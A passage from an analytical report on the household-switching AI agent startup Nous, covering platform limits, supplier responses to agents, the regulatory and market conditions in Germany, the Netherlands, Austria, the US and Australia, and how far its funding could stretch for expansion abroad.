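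Meta's limit on timing is more awkward for a service meant to act before the customer asks. A business can reply freely only within 24 hours of the customer's last message. Outside that window, it has to use a template message, which Meta classifies and charges for separately. Nous can still remind a member that a broadband contract is about to end, but its agent can't open the conversation with a free-form message.

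Losing WhatsApp would be a nuisance for Nous but probably wouldn't force it to close. Unlike Copilot on WhatsApp, Nous has accounts for its members, so it could keep their bills and contract dates and contact them by email. But some members would stop replying, so any switches that need their approval couldn't go ahead.

### Blocking agents or courting them

Some companies don't want AI agents on their websites. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Household suppliers could object to agents too, because customers who never compare prices are often their most profitable.

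In energy and broadband, though, the old supplier can do little to stop a switch, because the new supplier arranges it and the old one has to cooperate. An agent only needs the new supplier to accept an order, and that supplier gains a customer by accepting. Some suppliers may still turn agents away because of fraud or because they dislike customers who leave every year, but they would lose sales to their competitors.

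The old supplier could also stop the agent from logging in to download bills, which would make contract end dates harder to find. Subscription companies have more power to obstruct an agent, because there is no new supplier to handle the cancellation. If a streaming service refuses to deal with an agent, customers have to cancel themselves.

Price comparison sites may lose income from prominent placements if software does the choosing. But if people start asking agents to compare prices, a site that blocks them could lose those customers altogether. Two of the biggest UK sites moved towards agents in December, MoneySuperMarket as OpenAI's partner on the 2nd and Compare the Market with its open protocol a day later.

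Any agent, including Nous, could in principle use an open protocol, but a partnership favours the agent that signed it. A comparison site has little reason to offer equally good terms to a small company that wants to replace it. If Nous gets its car insurance quotes from a comparison site or one of its suppliers, a rival could put pressure on its prices or cut off the quotes. Direct agreements with insurers would be safer but take longer to build.

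## What would Nous need in order to work outside the UK?

Nous could take most of its software abroad, but in each country it would need new supplier connections, tariff data, switching procedures and insurance permissions. In a job advert, Nous described the UK's 30 million households as a start and said it wanted to go "far beyond" them. By early December 2026 it had not named its first foreign market. None of the four jobs on its careers page in July was for a foreign launch, but that was three months before it announced the funding.

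### What carries over

| Part of the product | What carries over | New work in each country |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reading and writing in many languages | Tests on local bills |
| Calendar and reminders | Nearly everything | Notice periods and public holidays |
| Long-running tasks | The software that resumes a paused job | The steps of each switch |
| Bank data | The program that spots repeated payments | A permitted source of the data |
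| Choosing a deal | The program that sorts offers | Tariff data and a local idea of "like-for-like" |
| Supplier connections | Very little | Agreements and software links |
| Car insurance | The way the agent asks questions | A licence, insurers and different questions |

Nous could reuse its document reading abroad, but it would need to test it on local paperwork before letting it trigger a switch. A German letter might give a price as 1.234,56 €, with a comma before the cents, and a program written for British bills could read that as about €1.23. In the supermarket experiment described earlier, two agents that did well in three countries scored close to chance in Sweden.

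Cancellation deadlines also work differently. Many German car policies run for the calendar year and require a month's notice, so the driver has to cancel by 30 November. An agent could correctly read 31 December as the end date, contact the driver in mid-December as it would in Britain, and be two weeks too late.

### Germany: easy to switch, for better and worse

Wechselpilot and SwitchUp have handled energy supplier switches for German households for years, so Nous would face established competitors there. The market is active, with about 14% of household electricity customers switching in 2024, according to the *Monitoringbericht 2025* (2026), the yearly report by Germany's energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) and competition authority (Bundeskartellamt).

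Since 6 June 2025, Germany's electricity industry has had to switch a customer's supplier within one working day, according to the municipality of Glattbach's *Häufig gestellte Fragen*. The customer must still wait out the old contract's notice period. Each connection has a permanent 11-digit number, which an agent can copy from the energy bill.

A name, address and meter number can be enough for an intermediary to start a switch, according to *Untergeschobene Energieverträge* (2024), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, on contracts that people never meant to sign. German law requires customers to agree in writing to a new supply contract outside the default tariff, and to give written authority to anyone who cancels the old one, but an email is enough for both. The federation complained in *Energiewirtschaftsrecht verbraucherfreundlich weiterentwickeln* (2024)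 that companies rarely check whether an intermediary has authority to switch a customer.

This is convenient for Nous, but it also helps dishonest sellers, and Nous would have to overcome the distrust they have caused. A 2020 vzbv survey of 1,000 households found that 19% had signed a contract of some kind in the previous two years that they didn't want in that form. The federation also asked for a procedure to reverse unwanted energy switches, but the regulator left it out of the one-day system. If Nous's agent copied the wrong connection number, the mistake could take effect within a day and be slow to undo.

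The possible savings depend mostly on how a home is heated. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) estimated in March that switching would save a household with typical use about €95 a year on electricity and €360 on gas. A household that heats with gas could therefore save about €455. If Nous charged €80 a year, a household without gas would be only about €15 better off.

These savings can shrink quickly. By the regulator's figures, 6.9 million households switched electricity supplier in 2024 and saved €2.3 billion, or about €333 each. In 2025, 6.7 million switched and saved €280 million, or about €42 each. The regulator may have calculated the two totals differently, and people who switch late in a year save for only a few months of it, but the drop is very large. According to Solarserver's *Strompreise* (2026), prices for new customers have also been rising since April 2026, which makes it harder to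 beat an older contract.

The Bundesnetzagentur is also getting more reports of problems at local network operators that make switching difficult. Germany has more than 800 of these operators, so an agent could work well in some towns but not in others.

### The neighbours have different rules

A service that works in Germany wouldn't automatically work in the Netherlands. By the summer of 2026, 8% of Dutch households had a dynamic energy contract, whose price follows the wholesale market, according to the competition and consumer regulator ACM. To compare one of these with a fixed deal, an agent needs data on when a household uses electricity as well as how much. It also needs data on whether the home has solar panels, because ACM says new standard contracts allow suppliers to charge those households for feeding electricity into the grid. Relatively few Dutch households switched or took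 fixed contracts that summer, and ACM suggested that high fixed prices had led people to wait.

Austria has made switching easier without an agent. Suppliers there must remind customers at least four weeks before a minimum contract term ends and let them move to a cheaper standard tariff of the same type if the supplier has one, according to the government press release *Rekord bei Stromanbieterwechseln* (OTS, 2026). The reminders would give Nous a reliable document to read, but they also give households part of Nous's service for free.

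### Why FCA permission stops at the border

Before Brexit, an insurance intermediary authorised by the FCA could sell across the European Economic Area after notifying the regulator. This right, known as passporting, ended for UK firms on 31 December 2020, and the trade agreement between the UK and the EU did not replace it. Nous therefore can't use any FCA status it has for insurance to sell a car policy to a household in Berlin or Amsterdam.

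The simplest solution is to work with a broker already registered in the EU. Nous would find the customer and collect the answers, and the broker would make the sale. But Nous would have to share the income and would depend on the broker's choice of insurers.

To sell insurance itself, Nous would need an EU company with real management and staff there. The company would have to register as an intermediary in one member state under the Insurance Distribution Directive, the EU law on selling insurance. It would need:

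- managers of good repute and staff with suitable knowledge
- professional indemnity insurance of more than €1.5 million for each claim
- a procedure for handling complaints
- a process for matching each policy to the customer's needs and disclosing how it earns its money

The new company could then passport into the other EEA countries, so Nous would go through the main registration only once. It would still have to find insurers and follow local rules in each country. Those rules can differ on whether a company may share its commission with customers. The Dutch switching service overstappen.nl returns part of its car insurance commission to customers as cashback, according to Scoupy's *How do we make our money?*. German law largely bans insurance intermediaries from doing this, apart from small gifts, so Nous could not simply copy the rewards it has paid British members.

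UK permission to read bank accounts isn't valid in other countries either. Nous could apply for its own permission in the EU, but buying the data from a company that already has permission would be quicker.

Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, that Google had kept its Gemini Spark agent's web errands out of the EEA, Switzerland and the UK without giving a reason. But OpenAI launched its dots in the EU on the same day as in the UK, so Nous would still have competition there.

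### The United States: one country, many markets

Only a little over a dozen US states and Washington DC let most households choose their electricity supplier. In the competitive parts of Texas, households have to choose a retailer, and a company called Energy Ogre will do this and switch them for a monthly fee. In Florida, the local utility is the only option, so Nous could not offer energy switching there.

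Where households can choose their supplier, a third party can generally arrange the switch with their permission. Texas requires electricity brokers to register with the state's utility commission, and retailers need proof of the customer's consent. Texans can share smart meter readings through a single website, Smart Meter Texas. Elsewhere, an agent may have to use each utility's own system or read the bills.

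There is no useful national figure for how much US households save on energy by switching supplier, and in some states switching can lose them money. A series of studies by the Massachusetts attorney general's office found that households with competing suppliers paid hundreds of millions of dollars more in total than their utility would have charged. An honest agent there might save people the most by moving them back to the utility.

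Car insurance is available in every US state, but a business needs a licence in each state where it sells, as do the people who sell it. A business licensed in its home state can usually get the other licences through a shared application system. A 10% saving on an assumed annual premium of $1,500 would be $150. Nous couldn't compare the whole market, because State Farm, one of the largest car insurers, sells through its own agents.

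Many American homes also have only one or two fast broadband providers, so negotiating with the existing provider is more useful than switching. US rivals such as Pine already negotiate for customers.

### Australia: better data and a cheap competitor

Australia has the best official data system of the three. Its Consumer Data Right lets people tell their bank or electricity retailer to send their data to a company they choose. An energy customer can share usage, billing and tariff details, so an agent doesn't have to extract them from a photograph of a bill. Nous would need accreditation from the competition regulator, or could work under a company that has it. Details of available electricity plans are public.

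By 2025 the government had not extended the system to broadband, mobile or car insurance. A 2024 law allows ministers to add "action initiation", which would let an accredited company send instructions such as a request to switch, but ministers must first approve each type of action and write rules for it.

Companies can already switch people to new energy plans by ordinary means. Bill Hero compares a member's uploaded bill with every publicly available energy plan and takes no commission, according to CHOICE's *Save on your energy bill*. It charges A$49 a year for electricity or gas, or A$79 for both, plus A$25 to carry out a switch. CHOICE is a consumer organisation, but it earns money when people sign up to Bill Hero.

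CHOICE reports that new Bill Hero subscribers save an average of A$350. If that figure is before fees, a member who subscribes for both fuels and pays for one switch would keep A$246 of it. Bill Hero also guarantees a saving of A$50 for one fuel. A member who saved exactly that much would be A$1 ahead after paying the subscription, or A$24 worse off if they had also paid for a switch.

The service covers New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia, Tasmania and south-east Queensland. Most households in Western Australia and the Northern Territory have no real choice of electricity supplier. For car insurance, Nous would need an Australian financial services licence or an arrangement with a company that has one. Either would cover the whole country.

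| | Germany | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a third party switch a household's energy? | Yes, with written authority | Yes, in states with a choice of supplier | Yes, with consent, in most of the populated areas |
| Where does the data come from? | Mainly bills | Bills, utilities and some state systems | Bills or the Consumer Data Right |
| How much can a household save on energy? | About €95 on electricity and €360 on gas | No reliable national figure, sometimes a loss | A$350 on average, according to Bill Hero's partner |
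| What does selling car insurance require? | An EU registration | A licence in each state | One national licence or a licensed partner |

### What could $17 million pay for?

The $17 million raise is worth about £12.7 million, and Nous has to spend some of it in the UK. The job site Welcome to the Jungle lists Nous as having 21 to 100 employees. Suppose it has 40, and each costs £100,000 a year including offices and computing. The UK business would then cost £8 million over two years. If revenue covered half of that and the planned UK products cost another £3 million, Nous would have £5.7 million left for expansion abroad.

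The next table compares three ways to spend the money. The comparison relies on assumed costs because Nous has not published a budget. The local team would have ten people, compared with five to seven in a Nous product team, to allow for supplier agreements, compliance and customer service. Each option assumes that attracting a household costs £30.

| Cost over two years | One country in depth | Three countries in depth | Admin product in ten countries |
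|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | £2.0 million for 10 people | £6.0 million for 30 people | £1.6 million for 8 people |
| Legal work, licences and insurance | £0.5 million | £1.5 million | £0.5 million |
| Attracting households | £1.8 million for 60,000 | £5.4 million for 180,000 | £1.8 million for 60,000 |
| **Total** | **£4.3 million** | **£12.9 million** | **£3.9 million** |

On these assumptions, Nous can afford one full launch. Three would cost slightly more than the whole round, and shared software would probably cut that cost by less than half. A nationwide US launch looks least realistic because of the state licences, but a trial in Texas alone would be possible.

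The admin product would read documents, keep the calendar and send reminders, without switching users to new providers. It is easier to launch because it needs few local connections, but Nous would still have to pay to attract people. Nous would earn no switching commission and would have no large saving to justify a subscription. It would also compete with general-purpose agents that already manage email and calendars. The product would work better as a cheap way to find out where people upload the most bills before Nous builds a switching service there.

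Ireland would be a sensible first step because its bills are in English and an insurance registration there could later cover the rest of the EEA. But it has only about two million households, so Germany offers far more room to grow if Nous can handle the language and the local competition. Heartcore's focus on young European companies is also weak evidence that Nous will expand within Europe.

The choice depends heavily on whether the UK business's revenue covers all its costs. If it did, Nous would have another £4 million for expansion and could probably afford a second country. If some of the $17 million arrived in 2024 or 2025 and Nous has already spent it, even one full launch could need more funding.
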